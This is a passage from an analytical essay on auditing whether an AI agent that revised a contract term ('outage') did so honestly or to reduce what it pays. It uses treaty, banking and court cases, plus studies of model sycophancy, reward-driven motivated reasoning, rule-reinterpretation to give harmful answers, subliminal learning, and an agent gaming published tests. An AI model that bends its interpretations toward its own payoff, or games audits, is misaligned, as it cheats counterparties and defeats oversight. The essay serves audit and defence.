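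Editors at one of the journals, *Annals of Internal Medicine*, objected that registry entries can be incomplete or out of date and that the full trial protocol is a better guide. B could face the same objection. If the original record of what counted as an outage was incomplete, details that A adds later will look like changes even when A had them in mind from the start.

### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

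In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited defences against long-range missiles. Article V banned both sides from developing, testing or deploying "ABM systems" based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. For 13 years, American officials generally took the ban to cover new technologies such as lasers.

In March 1983, President Reagan announced the research programme that became the Strategic Defense Initiative, which included work on lasers and other weapons in space. In October 1985, his national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said on television that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed the development and testing of systems that used new physical principles. Days later the administration called this broad reading fully justified, but said it would keep the programme within the narrower reading.

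Both sides could cite the text. Article II defined an ABM system as a system to counter strategic missiles, "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. In *The ABM Treaty and the Strategic Defense Initiative* (1986), Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, argued that this wording limited the term to the technology of 1972. In Agreed Statement D, which accompanied the treaty, the parties agreed to discuss limits on systems using "other physical principles" if anyone created them. Sofaer thought this statement would have been unnecessary if the treaty already covered such systems.

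Abram and Antonia Chayes replied in *Testing and Development of "Exotic" Systems under the ABM Treaty* (1986). On the narrow reading, the word "currently" shows that the list of components was only an example, and anything that does the job of an ABM system is one. Agreed Statement D still has a purpose, because the treaty allowed each side a few fixed defences on land, and the statement stopped either side from using that permission to deploy lasers.

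They also disagreed about the negotiating record, most of which was secret. Sofaer argued that Soviet negotiators had resisted limits on unknown devices, so the United States could not have held the Soviet Union to the narrow reading and should not be bound by it either. Gerard Smith, who had led the American delegation, defended the narrow reading, while Paul Nitze, another delegate, came to accept the broad one. In 1987, after examining the secret record, Senator Sam Nunn concluded that it supported the narrow reading.

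The timing counts against the administration, but not very heavily. The new reading appeared two and a half years after the programme it would benefit. A defender could say that nobody had needed to settle the question before 1983, and that Sofaer took up his post only in 1985. The administration's own earlier statements are more damaging. Its reports to Congress on the arms-control effects of weapons programmes had applied the ban on space-based systems to directed-energy weapons, such as lasers. Those reports serve the same purpose as B's test cases, but they are not conclusive, since the officials who wrote them may not have studied the negotiating record.

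The administration also gained little at first, because it kept observing the narrow reading, though it left the broad one available. In 1993, two months after ending the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Clinton administration formally returned to the narrow reading. Each government changed the reading when doing so suited it, so the timing cannot show which reading was correct. One of them may have adopted the correct reading because it was convenient.

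### Disputes also reveal real ambiguity

The defence that nobody had needed an answer before is a serious objection to the timing test. A's engineers may never have asked whether a slow service counts as an outage until 400 customers wanted to know on 3 March. People find out where a term is unclear through disputes, so honest refinements should cluster after them too.

Priest and Klein's standard model of litigation, which Landeo describes, shows how this can happen without bias. Each side estimates what a court would award, with random errors that average zero. They go to trial only if the plaintiff's estimate exceeds the defendant's by more than the legal costs they would save by settling. Clear cases rarely produce such a gap, so the cases that reach court tend to be close. If A and B are both honest, their disputes will likewise concentrate on incidents near the border of "outage", where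 A has the most to learn.

B can respond by comparing disputes where a clearer meaning would favor A with disputes where it would favor B. An honest party should refine its terms about equally often in both groups. Suppose B lists 16 disputes about unclear incidents. In 8, the clearer meaning would have lowered A's bill, and in the other 8 it would have raised it. The table gives two possible histories.

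| History | Revisions after the 8 disputes where clarity would save A money | Revisions after the 8 disputes where clarity would cost A money | Chance of a split at least this favourable to A if payoff is irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| A revises after most disputes | 6 | 5 | 50% |
| A revises mainly when it gains | 6 | 1 | 2% |

A made six favourable revisions soon after disputes in both histories, so those revisions alone can't distinguish the two. In the first history, honest learning would produce this cluster of revisions. In the second, A noticed ambiguity almost only when doing so was advantageous.

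The comparison depends on who decides what the clearer meaning would have been. If B decides after seeing which terms A revised, it can sort the disputes to fit its accusation. An outsider should sort them without knowing which terms A revised. The two groups of disputes should also involve similar amounts of money, because any company deals with a dispute over 40,000 sooner than one over 100.

B should also include complaints that A settled quietly. In Priest and Klein's model, plaintiffs win about half of the cases that go to trial, but Landeo notes that this holds only when the loser loses as much as the winner gains. B therefore can't assume that half of all clarifications should favour A. A ruling on one slowdown would give B 100 and could cost A 40,000, since 399 other customers could rely on it. This gives A a strong reason to pay B in any case it expects to lose and leave the definition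 unchanged. A would then appear to be right most of the time in a list of formal disputes, even though customers who never complained were not paid.

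## Whether the new meaning is used where it costs the reviser

A owes credits for outages, but it may also collect them. Suppose A rents servers from a hosting company, C, which has promised A 50 for each "outage". After its update, A tells B that a slow service is not an outage. That same week, C's servers run slowly for an hour, and A sends C a claim for an outage.

The consistency test checks whether a reviser uses its new concept where doing so costs it money. If A has learned something about slow services, the lesson should apply to C's services as well as A's own. A's contract with C reverses the payoff, so this test comes closer to answering the reversed-payoff question than the timing or merit of the change does. But B sees only whether A applies a revision it has already made, not whether A would have made it if A had only ever collected credits.

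A failure is stronger evidence for B than a pass. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5 per cent of honest revisers fail the test through oversight and 50 per cent of opportunistic ones fail it. If B starts with a 20 per cent probability of opportunism, a failure raises it to about 71 per cent and a pass lowers it to about 12 per cent.

### Where B can look

B can start with A's other contracts. Suppose that before the update A claimed credits from C for 20 incidents, of which 8 were slowdowns. Under the new concept A should stop claiming for slowdowns, which would have cost it 400 over that period. B should compare A's claims before and after the update, because the two contracts may have differed from the start. If A never claimed for C's slowdowns, it loses nothing by not claiming now, and B learns little from that. If A no longer counts any of its own 15 slowdowns but still claims for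 C's, B has good reason to complain. B should first check that the same version of the model made both sets of decisions, since A's purchasing department may still be running the old one. B will probably also need an auditor, because A's contract with C is likely to be confidential.

A also uses the concept in internal decisions, such as when to wake an engineer and how much money to set aside for credits. A mistake there costs A itself, so A has a reason to use the categories that work best. If A reports 28 outages to B while its finance department sets aside enough for 40, B can ask why. (A might reply that the reserve covers the chance of losing a dispute with B.)

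The most controlled probe is to keep the facts the same and swap the parties. B takes the record of an incident, exchanges the names of provider and customer, and asks A for a verdict on each version. People remember their first answer, but B can give the two versions to fresh copies of a model that share no memory. Suppose B does this for n incidents. Let s be the number that A calls outages only when A is the customer, and r the number that A calls outages only when A is the provider. Then:

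swap gap = (s − r) / n

Random inconsistency should add about equally to s and r, so on average it doesn't affect the gap between them. If B tests 100 incidents and finds that s is 12 and r is 2, the gap is 10 per cent. If A's side made no difference, at least 12 of the 14 changed verdicts would favour A only about 0.6 per cent of the time. B should also run the old version, because if the old version shows the same gap, the update didn't cause it.

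### Banks that share a borrower

Banks sometimes share a large loan in a group called a *syndicate*, and each bank estimates how likely the borrower is to default. As with trading risk, a lower estimate reduces the capital a bank must hold. This matters most to a bank with little capital to spare, so comparing estimates within a syndicate shows how parties with different stakes judge the same facts.

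Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, used estimates that American supervisors collected every quarter from 15 very large banks, covering 14,870 loans between 2010 and 2013. For each loan and quarter, they measured how far each bank's estimate was from the median of the banks' estimates. On average, one bank's estimates were 25 per cent below the median and another's were 69 per cent above it.

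Banks with less capital tended to estimate lower probabilities of default on their loans. When a bank's capital ratio was one percentage point lower, its estimate was about 0.07 percentage points lower, which is sizeable given that the median estimate was only 0.7 per cent. When Plosser and Santos averaged the estimates over whole loan portfolios, banks short of capital and banks with capital to spare differed by about a percentage point. By their calculations, cutting an estimate from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent would reduce the capital required for a typical loan by about a sixth.

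Because the banks were judging the same borrower at the same time, differences between borrowers can't explain the pattern. Plosser and Santos also compared each bank with itself over time, because bolder banks might both hold less capital and see less risk. A bank's risk estimates were lower, relative to the other banks', when its capital ratio was lower, which a fixed attitude to risk would not explain. Incompetence doesn't explain it well either, since it should produce errors in both directions.

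Banks might also join only the loans they feel optimistic about. Plosser and Santos checked this by looking at the banks that arranged the loans, because those banks had other reasons to take part, such as fees and their relationship with the borrower. The link between low capital and low estimates was even stronger among these banks in the first quarter after a loan began.

The link was also stronger when a low estimate would save a bank more capital, as with loans that made up a large part of its portfolio. It was about twice as strong for private companies as for publicly traded ones, which outsiders know more about. B could similarly check whether A reads "outage" most narrowly when an incident is expensive or hard for B to observe.

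Plosser and Santos then compared the banks' reported estimates with an internal decision, the interest rate on each loan. A bank that believes its low estimate should use it to set its rates. For each bank, they fitted an equation that predicted interest rates from the reported probability of default and the terms of the loan. The equations explained less of the variation in rates at banks with less capital, which suggests that these banks set rates using information they had left out of their reported estimates. These banks also charged more interest per unit of reported risk, as one would expect if they had underreported the risk.

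This is good evidence against sincere optimism, but the pricing comparison rests on only eight banks, and the link between capital and explanatory power is marginally significant. Some of the 15 banks were also in a trial period, when their estimates did not yet determine their official capital requirements. The published version, *Banks' incentives and inconsistent risk models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018), concludes that banks underreport risk in response to capital constraints. But comparing each bank with the median can show only which estimates are relatively low, not which are accurate.

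### Two rules for one borrower

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2014) could check accuracy because their German data showed which loans later defaulted. Plosser and Santos describe the design as relying on companies with at least two loans from the same bank. The bank's own model set the capital requirement for one loan, and the regulator's standard formula set it for the other. A low estimate of risk therefore reduced the capital the bank had to hold for the first loan but not for the second.

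The banks reported lower default probabilities for loans they assessed with their own models, yet those loans defaulted more often. The reported probabilities were too low by about 0.5 to 1 percentage point. The banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests they knew about the extra risk.

Comparing loans within a bank rules out differences in banks' overall skill or boldness as an explanation. The actual defaults rule out the defence that the lower estimates were more accurate. The interest rates are less conclusive evidence against an honest mistake, because a bank may charge more for other reasons, such as weaker collateral. The employees who set interest rates also may not have built the model. In that case the bank had the information, but no one person had to misreport it, and something similar could happen between A's engineers and its billing system.

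### The "Middle of the River"

Courts have a version of the consistency test called *judicial estoppel*, which prevents a party from winning a case with one position and then adopting the opposite one when its interests change. In *New Hampshire v. Maine* (2001), the U.S. Supreme Court applied this rule to a phrase in a 1740 decree by King George II that placed the boundary between the two territories at the "Middle of the River" Piscataqua.

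During a dispute over lobster fishing in the 1970s, New Hampshire and Maine agreed that the phrase meant the middle of the main shipping channel, and the Court accepted their reading. The judgment fixed only their boundary at sea. In 2000 New Hampshire sued over the inland part of the river and argued that the boundary ran along the Maine shore. That reading would have given it the whole river and a naval shipyard.

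The Court dismissed the case mainly because New Hampshire's new position clearly contradicted its old one, the Court had accepted the old one, and New Hampshire would now gain an unfair advantage at Maine's expense. The Court did not decide what the king had meant, so New Hampshire may have lost even though its new reading was more historically accurate. Judicial estoppel avoids a difficult inquiry into motive, but it can hold a party to a reading that was wrong.

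The Court accepted that a party may still change its position if the old one was a mistake, or if essential facts or public policy have changed. New Hampshire argued that it had agreed to the earlier reading without a searching inquiry into the history. The Court found that the state had made one, and that the records it now relied on had been just as available in the 1970s. If A says it has learned that slow services are different, B could similarly ask which of the data behind that conclusion A already had when it last claimed from C.

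The legal rule is narrower than the test B needs, because it covers only positions taken in legal proceedings, and courts usually ask whether the earlier position succeeded. If C refused to pay for a slowdown, a court would have less reason to hold A to its claim, but the claim would still show how A understood "outage". New Hampshire was interpreting the same phrase in the same decree both times, while A has separate contracts with B and C and may have a good reason to read them differently.

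### When a word should change its meaning

Suppose C hosts A's payment system, which stops working if replies take more than a second, while B's customers barely notice a short delay. A slow server then deprives A of what it paid C for but does B little harm. A could reasonably count the slowdown as an outage under its contract with C but not under its contract with B. An inconsistency should count against A only if no difference in the contracts' purposes explains it.

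The syndicated loans show how to separate the two kinds of difference. Each bank estimates the probability that a borrower will default and how much the bank would lose if that happened. Plosser and Santos note that the loss can properly vary, because some banks are better at recovering money. The probability of default is a fact about the borrower, so it shouldn't depend on which bank estimates it. Plosser and Santos found the link with capital in the default probabilities but not in the loss estimates taken alone, so the banks' stakes mattered for the estimates that should have agreed. Similarly, A's count of failed requests shouldn't depend on who pays, even if the number of failures that deserves a credit does.

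If A says the contracts serve different purposes, B can check whether A applies that explanation in other cases. Suppose A says C's slowdowns count because they interrupt payments. Then A shouldn't claim for a slowdown when no payments were due, and it should pay B when a slowdown interrupts B's payments. The explanation is more credible if A recorded it before B complained.

Swapping the parties avoids most of this problem, because the contract and its purpose stay the same. But A normally knows more about the causes of its own incidents than about C's, so B must include the same facts in both versions. Otherwise A could honestly reach different verdicts because it has different information.

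### Language models and the side they are on

There is little direct evidence on whether AI agents read a contract differently when they or their operators have to pay. The closest experiments change which side the person asking is on, which resembles A's position if A's operator is the one asking.

In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) wrote 60 disputes on matters such as loans, inheritance and shared housing. Each prompt contained both parties' full accounts, labelled "my side" and "their side", and asked the model which party it would side with. They swapped the labels and reversed the order of the accounts without changing their text.

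Both models tested tended to favour whichever party was the user. For GPT-4.1, changing a position from "theirs" to "mine" shifted the log odds in its favour by 9.34 on average, enough to turn odds of 100 to 1 against the position into slightly more than 100 to 1 in favour. The shift was 16.1 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a smaller model, which favoured the user in all 60 disputes. GPT-4.1 leaned against the user in a minority of disputes, so large biases in individual cases could cancel out to an average near zero.

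Telling the models to be fair didn't reliably help. When Christian and Mazor told GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic, it became biased against the user. They had more success with a "blinded" copy of the model, which saw the parties only under labels such as "Person D" and "Person Q". When they gave GPT-4.1 the blinded copy's verdict, it followed it 79 per cent of the time, but more often when the verdict favoured the user (83 per cent) than when it didn't (76 per cent).

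Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes "knowingly sycophantic". That seems too strong, because a model could produce the same pattern without knowing it was being sycophantic, by treating both the blinded verdict and the user's side as reasons for an answer. Whatever the explanation, the blinded copy is useful to B, who can remove the companies' names and roles from an incident and see whether A's verdict changes.

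Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, ran a larger study with newer models but a looser comparison. They took 1,000 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had sided with the original poster in each story, and a second version told it from the other party's point of view. The pairs came from ELEPHANT, a benchmark that Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Social Sycophancy*. The table shows how often each model cleared both narrators of blame when the researchers used the developer interface and when they used the one for ordinary users.

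| Model | Developer interface | Consumer interface |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.1% | 20.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.1% | 38.3% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20.4% | 44.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82.3% | 43.0% |

The two versions of a story differ in wording and emphasis, so some of these verdicts may reflect the text rather than the narrator's side. A model that rarely blames anyone would also clear both narrators. The differences between interfaces are more directly useful to B. Although Klem and Peters couldn't identify the cause, these differences show that B should test the system that classifies its incidents, since the same model may behave differently elsewhere.

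A model may be biased towards the user even if nobody trained it to please people. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) found that in three open models this bias was largely present before they were trained on human preferences. B should therefore not blame the retraining without comparing A's swap gap before and after the update.

Even irrelevant changes to a prompt can alter a model's verdict. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reports that, across twelve tests for bias, the median 2026 language model changed 9.7 of every 100 verdicts beyond what chance would explain. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), eight of the models acting as judges showed a significant bias related to the order of the parties and their arguments. If B always names the provider first, swapping the companies also swaps their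 order, and B could mistake a preference for whichever company is named first for self-interest. B should run every incident in both orders and check how many verdicts change and whom the changes favour.

### A concept that is narrow everywhere

Suppose A passes every probe. It stops claiming credits for C's slowdowns, uses the new categories internally and gives the same verdict when B swaps the parties. In the earlier example, this costs A 400 in credits from C, but the narrower concept saves it 1,200 on B's contract. If A's 400 customers all have similar logs, it saves 480,000, so even an opportunistic reviser could easily afford to apply the new meaning consistently.

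Drift shaped by payoffs may pass the consistency test even if no one intends it to. If A's operator kept a version because its payouts were low, that version may apply the same narrow concept to C's incidents as to A's. The test is therefore better at catching a reviser that switches between two meanings than one that has adopted a single profitable meaning.

If A passes this test, B should give the result more weight the more consistency costs A. If A collected 480,000 a year in credits from C and owed B only 4,000, narrowing "outage" in both contracts would be strong evidence of honesty, because A would lose far more than it gained. A company that mostly pays credits can't offer evidence that strong, even if its revision is honest.

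## Where the retraining data came from

If A applies one narrow meaning of "outage" everywhere, B can't tell from A's verdicts how A arrived at that meaning, but might be able to tell from A's training records. People who change their minds can rarely list the experiences responsible, and nobody can replay those experiences with one left out. But a trained model's recent history is a set of files, so someone who has them can repeat the training with one thing changed.

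### What the record should contain

B, or an auditor acting for B, needs a record of every incident that A used in retraining, with its label. The record should also include the incidents that A considered but left out. It should show who selected and labelled the data, what instructions they followed, and whether they knew what an outage costs A.

The auditor also needs the reward signal, the score that training pushes a model to increase. If that score included profit per customer, B's credits influenced the training even if nobody mentioned them. The record should also list every version A trained and give A's reason for releasing the one it chose, because the payoff may have influenced only that choice.

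Few developers have published records like this. *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (2023) noted that developers tended to make general, unverifiable claims about their data, especially for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and reinforcement learning (training by reward). A's concept of an outage probably changed at one of those stages.

Labels need particular care because they depend on human judgement and A could alter them later. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) studies how to verify a computation on confidential data when the result depends on outside answers, such as a person's judgement. It proves that no method can do this for every such computation without revealing something about the data, but that it becomes possible if the source signs each answer cryptographically. If A's labellers signed each label as they made it,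 the signatures would show who gave the label and that nobody had changed it since, but not whether the labeller was right.

### True data with a slanted selection

A can retrain on only accurate records and still end up with a distorted concept. Suppose A's archive holds 200 slow incidents, and customers lost orders in 80 of them, or 40 per cent. A's model counts a type of incident as an outage if it estimates at least a 25 per cent chance of lost orders. A's operator puts all 120 harmless incidents into the training set, but only 20 of the 80 harmful ones. Customers lost orders in only 14 per cent of these 140 incidents, so the model learns that slow services are not outages.

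An auditor who checked the 140 records one at a time would find no errors. A prediction test might not expose the problem either, because an estimate of 14 per cent would look accurate on any held-out incidents the operator had selected in the same way.

The list of omitted incidents would show the auditor that the operator kept one in four of the harmful incidents and all of the harmless ones. The auditor could then count each remaining harmful incident four times, which restores the balance to 80 harmful and 120 harmless, and the estimate to 40 per cent. Without the list, the auditor could not tell from the training set that it needs correcting.

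### Rewards that change how a model reads a rule

A slanted reward can have a similar effect even when the data are representative. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (Howe and Carroll, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train copies of a small language model, Llama 3 8B Instruct. Some copies earned rewards for recommending safe options and others for recommending risky ones. Another set learned to prefer either immediate or delayed benefits. Each trained model then received a "constitution", a list of written principles that favoured the opposite choice.

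Over ten rounds of training, the models followed these principles less and less. Their written reasoning also became more *motivated*, meaning that the models misread the principles or played them down to justify conclusions they already favoured. A larger model rated the reasoning on a five-point scale. One of the researchers independently rated 50 examples, and 46 of those scores were within a point of the larger model's.

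This experiment is fairly close to a direct test of the reversed-payoff question. When Howe and Carroll reversed the reward, the models' reasoning favoured the opposite conclusion. But they also reversed the constitution each time, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. Their models also received the principles only after training, as instructions, whereas A learned what "outage" meant before the update.

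In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to follow five rules, one of which was not to help anyone cause serious harm. They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems. For comparison, they gave the same rewards to the original model, which they had not taught the rules.

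After 60 training steps, the original model gave harmful answers to 82 per cent of the test requests, up from 8 per cent. The models that had learned the rules reached 60 per cent and had roughly caught up by step 120. In 92 per cent of their harmful answers, the reasoning included an argument that the rules didn't cover the request, for example because a shiv (a makeshift knife) was "just a small weapon". Only 34 per cent of the original model's harmful answers included this kind of argument. Learning the rules seems to have affected how the models justified harmful answers more than whether they gave them.

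This is the closest evidence I know of that a payoff can narrow an agreed term. Under the reward, the models still cited the rule but decided that it covered fewer cases. Rewarding them for following their rules on some of the other prompts slowed the change, but harmful answers still reached 65 per cent by step 120.

These results make it more plausible that payoffs can shape sincere drift. If training had rewarded A's model for concluding that slow services fall outside the contract, the model could produce a reasoned case for that conclusion. B therefore shouldn't take a good argument for the change as evidence that the argument caused it. However, Khursheed and colleagues rewarded rule-breaking directly, while B's credits might be a tiny part of A's reward. They also didn't test whether the models would call a shiv a small weapon when the answer didn't affect their reward, so the models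 may have learned an excuse rather than a new concept.

### Traits carried by unrelated data

The influence could come from training examples that aren't about outages, so an auditor who looks only at the outage examples might miss it. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called *subliminal learning*. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. The experimenters tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and have it continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything else, then fine-tune a "student" model on the numbers. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it often names the cat.

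In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026), one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, chose "cat" in 3.1 per cent of answers before training and in 91.1 per cent after training on the cat-loving teacher's numbers. A control student, trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference, chose it in 2.9 per cent. Fine-tuning on numbers had no such effect by itself, so the teacher's preference caused the change.

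The bias can also enter through selection. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes a broader group of effects, "covert influence", in which a human reader or language model judge finds little or no trace of the bias in the data. In one variant, the training data are only pairs selected from an existing dataset.

It is unclear how far this applies to a concept like "outage". *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirmed the central result but found one model that didn't show the effect. With the original method, *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found a meaningful effect in only one of four models, and none when the bias was a more complex statement, such as "AI is superior to humans". A narrower definition of an outage seems closer to that kind of statement than to a fondness for cats.

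Nief and colleagues also found that the effect disappeared when they adjusted all of the student's parameters instead of training a small add-on, which is a common method and needs less computing power. The effect depended on the model's standing instructions too. In one test, 97.9 per cent of a student's answers contained "wolf" under the instructions used in training, but 0.9 per cent did under different ones.

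However, models can pass on more than simple preferences in this way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher model trained to count letters passed some of this skill to a student through its answers to ordinary instructions. The student's accuracy reached 59.8 per cent in one set-up, compared with about 27 per cent for the original model. A student built on a different base model gained nothing. Successive versions of A probably share a base model, so an earlier version could pass on its biases if it wrote some of the new training data. The record should therefore name the model that generated each synthetic example, including examples unrelated to outages.

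### Retraining without the contested parts

B's best test is *counterfactual retraining*, in which the auditor repeats the retraining without the part B objects to and checks whether the term's meaning still changes. B should ask the auditor to remove any reward for low payouts and to replace A's selection of slow incidents with ones drawn at random from the archive. The auditor shouldn't delete the slow incidents altogether, because if A really learned from them that slow incidents are different, that would undo an honest refinement too.

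Suppose the auditor retrains the pre-update version of A in four ways, ten times each, with different random seeds. The figures are invented. The number of outages found in the 1,000-incident log has a standard deviation of 2 between runs of the same type of retraining.

| Retraining | Average outages | Average bill |
|---|---|---|
| A's own data and reward | 29 | 2,900 |
| A's data, no reward for low payouts | 30 | 3,000 |
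| Random selection, A's reward | 36 | 3,600 |
| Random selection, no reward for low payouts | 37 | 3,700 |

The old version counted 40 outages, and A's own method counts 29 on average, which is 11 fewer. About 8 of those 11 come from the contested parts, and the other 3 would probably have dropped out of the count anyway. The 95 per cent margin of error on a difference between two rows is about 1.9 outages, so the effect of the selection is clear, but the apparent effect of the reward could be due to chance.

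The repeats matter because training is partly random. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reran one training recipe with only the seed changed. Results varied between runs by roughly twice the usual error bar, which reflects only the limited number of test questions. With one run of each kind, B could easily mistake a lucky seed for the effect of the data.

The average can also miss a change in the spread of results between runs. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) point out that some training examples greatly change this spread without necessarily changing the average. A wider spread would give A's operator more scope to choose a cheap version.

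Repeat runs can expose that kind of choice. If the operator released the cheapest of nine versions, that version would find about 3 fewer outages than the average one. Removing data or rewards would not reveal this, because the payoff was never part of the training. Repeat runs would show the auditor only that the released version was unusually cheap for its training recipe. That could still be luck, so B needs the list of discarded versions.

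Rewards are harder to remove when the model's decisions determine what data it is later trained on. Suppose A's engineers investigate only the incidents that the model classifies as outages, and their reports become training data for the next round. The auditor could remove the reward and reuse the old reports, but the rewarded model influenced which reports exist. Or the auditor could let the model start again and collect new reports. Rege (2026) proves in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* that reusing old data generally can't reveal what would happen if the model collected new data, and gives an example in which the two methods produce opposite results. Collecting new reports is closer to the reversed-payoff question, but it requires new incidents or a realistic simulation.

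Counterfactual retraining is expensive, even though the auditor repeats only the update, not the model's original training. If each run cost 500, the 40 runs in the table would cost 20,000. B wouldn't spend that to recover 1,200, but A's 400 customers together might, since they could have lost 480,000. The auditor would also need the old model, the full archive, the training code and suitable hardware. A may be reluctant to share all this with B, but could let an independent auditor run the tests on A's machines.

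### Estimating influence without retraining

Cheaper methods estimate which training examples shaped a particular verdict. To see how the simplest ones work, suppose the model takes one more training step on example z. The step changes each parameter in the direction that reduces the model's error on z. If B wants to know how this affects the model's score for "outage" on incident 412, the answer is roughly:

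change in score ≈ −η × (∇score · ∇error)

η is the size of the step. ∇score lists how much the score would change if each parameter increased slightly, and ∇error does the same for the error on z. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. A large negative answer suggests that z pushed the model away from calling incident 412 an outage. *Influence functions*, a more elaborate method, estimate what would happen if training gave z slightly more weight and the model settled into a new optimum.

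The result depends on the exact question the auditor asks. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ranked training examples by their influence on a simple image classifier, which they could compute almost exactly. Ranking examples by the effect of deleting them gave a different order from ranking them by the effect of giving them more weight. The ranking based on a single training step was nearly unrelated to the one based on finding a new optimum. B and A should therefore agree on the question before anyone computes an answer. The behaviour that matters to B is the total bill on the test cases, not the model's average error.

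The agreement should also cover the training data attribution method. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim about what influenced a model.

These estimates are sometimes useful. In one test in *DATE-LM* (2025), researchers planted false facts in the training data, such as "Canada" in place of "Italy". They then removed the ten examples that each method ranked highest and retrained the models. The models repeated the false facts less often when the removed examples were chosen using these estimates than when they were chosen by simpler methods. But *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies of language models in which the estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of actually removing or reweighting data.

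B's case is also particularly hard because many methods assume that a group's influence is the sum of its members' influences. If 120 training examples all describe slow services as harmless, removing any one of them may change nothing because 119 remain. The predicted effect of removing all 120 would then be zero, even though doing so could restore the old concept. Gunn (2026), in *How to sketch a learning algorithm*, identifies the removal of many closely related examples as a weakness of this assumption. Gunn also says that no existing method can predict the effect of deleting data from real AI systems to any desired accuracy. His own method is meant to do so, but halving its error takes roughly four times as much computation, and he has tested its main assumption only on a very small model.

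So influence estimates are most useful for deciding what to test. An auditor could use them to find the few hundred most suspicious examples among thousands, then retrain the model without those.

### Proving which data A used

All of these tests assume that A hands over its real training data. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduces "Proof-of-Training-Data", a procedure that lets a developer convince an outsider which data produced a model. The developer hands over a *training transcript* containing the data, the code and copies of the model saved during training. The outsider then checks that each saved copy has an especially strong memory of the data it was supposedly just trained on, and reruns a few suspicious segments of the training. In experiments on GPT-2, a small language model, the new checks used about 1.3 per cent as much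 compute as the original training.

Choi and colleagues present these tools as a first proposal. The checks can miss small amounts of undeclared data, and they don't apply to reinforcement learning. Those are two of the most likely ways for a payoff to shape the meaning of "outage". Choi and colleagues also discuss earlier research showing that some training records don't uniquely identify the data.

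More recent methods are stronger. In *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026), the developer's system records a compact fingerprint of the model before and after every update, and a fingerprint of the data used. It links these records in a signed chain and replays a random sample of updates to check that the declared data produce the declared change. An outsider can then ask whether a particular example was used in training. In tests on models with up to about 2 billion parameters, this slowed training by at most a factor of 1.19.

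Liu and Sharma replayed 1 per cent of updates, which works well for detecting large-scale tampering. If 300 updates used false data, the chance of replaying at least one of them is about 95 per cent. But narrowing "outage" in a small fine-tuning run might take only 10 updates, and the chance of replaying at least one of those is under 10 per cent. B should ask for a much higher rate in a short run, where replaying the same share of updates also takes less compute. Replaying a quarter of the updates would raise the chance to about 94 per cent.

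A might refuse to reveal its data at all. *Zero-knowledge proofs* let someone prove a statement about secret information without revealing it. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes systems that prove every step of a training run in this way. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that this still takes too much computation to be practical for large language models, and instead proves properties of the finished model. The developer commits to a model before the auditor chooses the test questions, so the developer can't adjust the model to suit them. For the operations tested, a proof took less than a minute for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters. B could use this method to confirm that A's committed model counts 28 outages, but B wouldn't learn which data led to that count.

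### Why A chose that process

Even a complete and verified record shows only what A did, not why. Suppose it confirms that A's operator left out 60 of the 80 harmful slow incidents, and retraining confirms that this omission narrowed "outage". The operator might have left them out to save money. Or A's lawyers might have had those 60 files because customers had claimed compensation for lost orders, and nobody thought to ask for them.

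If A left the incidents out because the lawyers had the files, it would have left them out even if doing so had raised its bill, so the change wasn't opportunistic drift. It wasn't honest refinement either, because the full evidence didn't support the change. To test this explanation, B could look for a selection rule that A wrote before it knew how the rule would affect its bill, and check whether A also left the lawyers' files out of other training sets where including them would have saved it money.

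A's operator may have rewarded profit per customer across all its products for years before it signed a contract with B. In that case, nobody chose the reward to narrow the meaning of "outage". But the change is still opportunistic drift if removing the credits from the reward reliably restores the old meaning.

B may not need to determine the operator's motives to get a remedy, because A can put the 60 missing incidents back and retrain regardless of why they are missing.

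## Whether a test can hold against an agent that knows it

If A knows how B will judge its next revision, A can look for one that will pass. B can hardly hide its methods, because A would not accept a verdict under rules it had never seen, and anyone could guess that B will look at who gained, when, and where the training data came from.

A test here is a published rule that takes the evidence about a revision and returns pass or fail. The rule must rarely fail an honest reviser, because a false alarm could end a useful contract or discourage A from improving its model. Suppose B allows false alarms in at most 5 per cent of cases. A reads the rule, then chooses its revision, training data and release date to pass. The test is *manipulable* if an opportunistic A can be nearly sure of passing.

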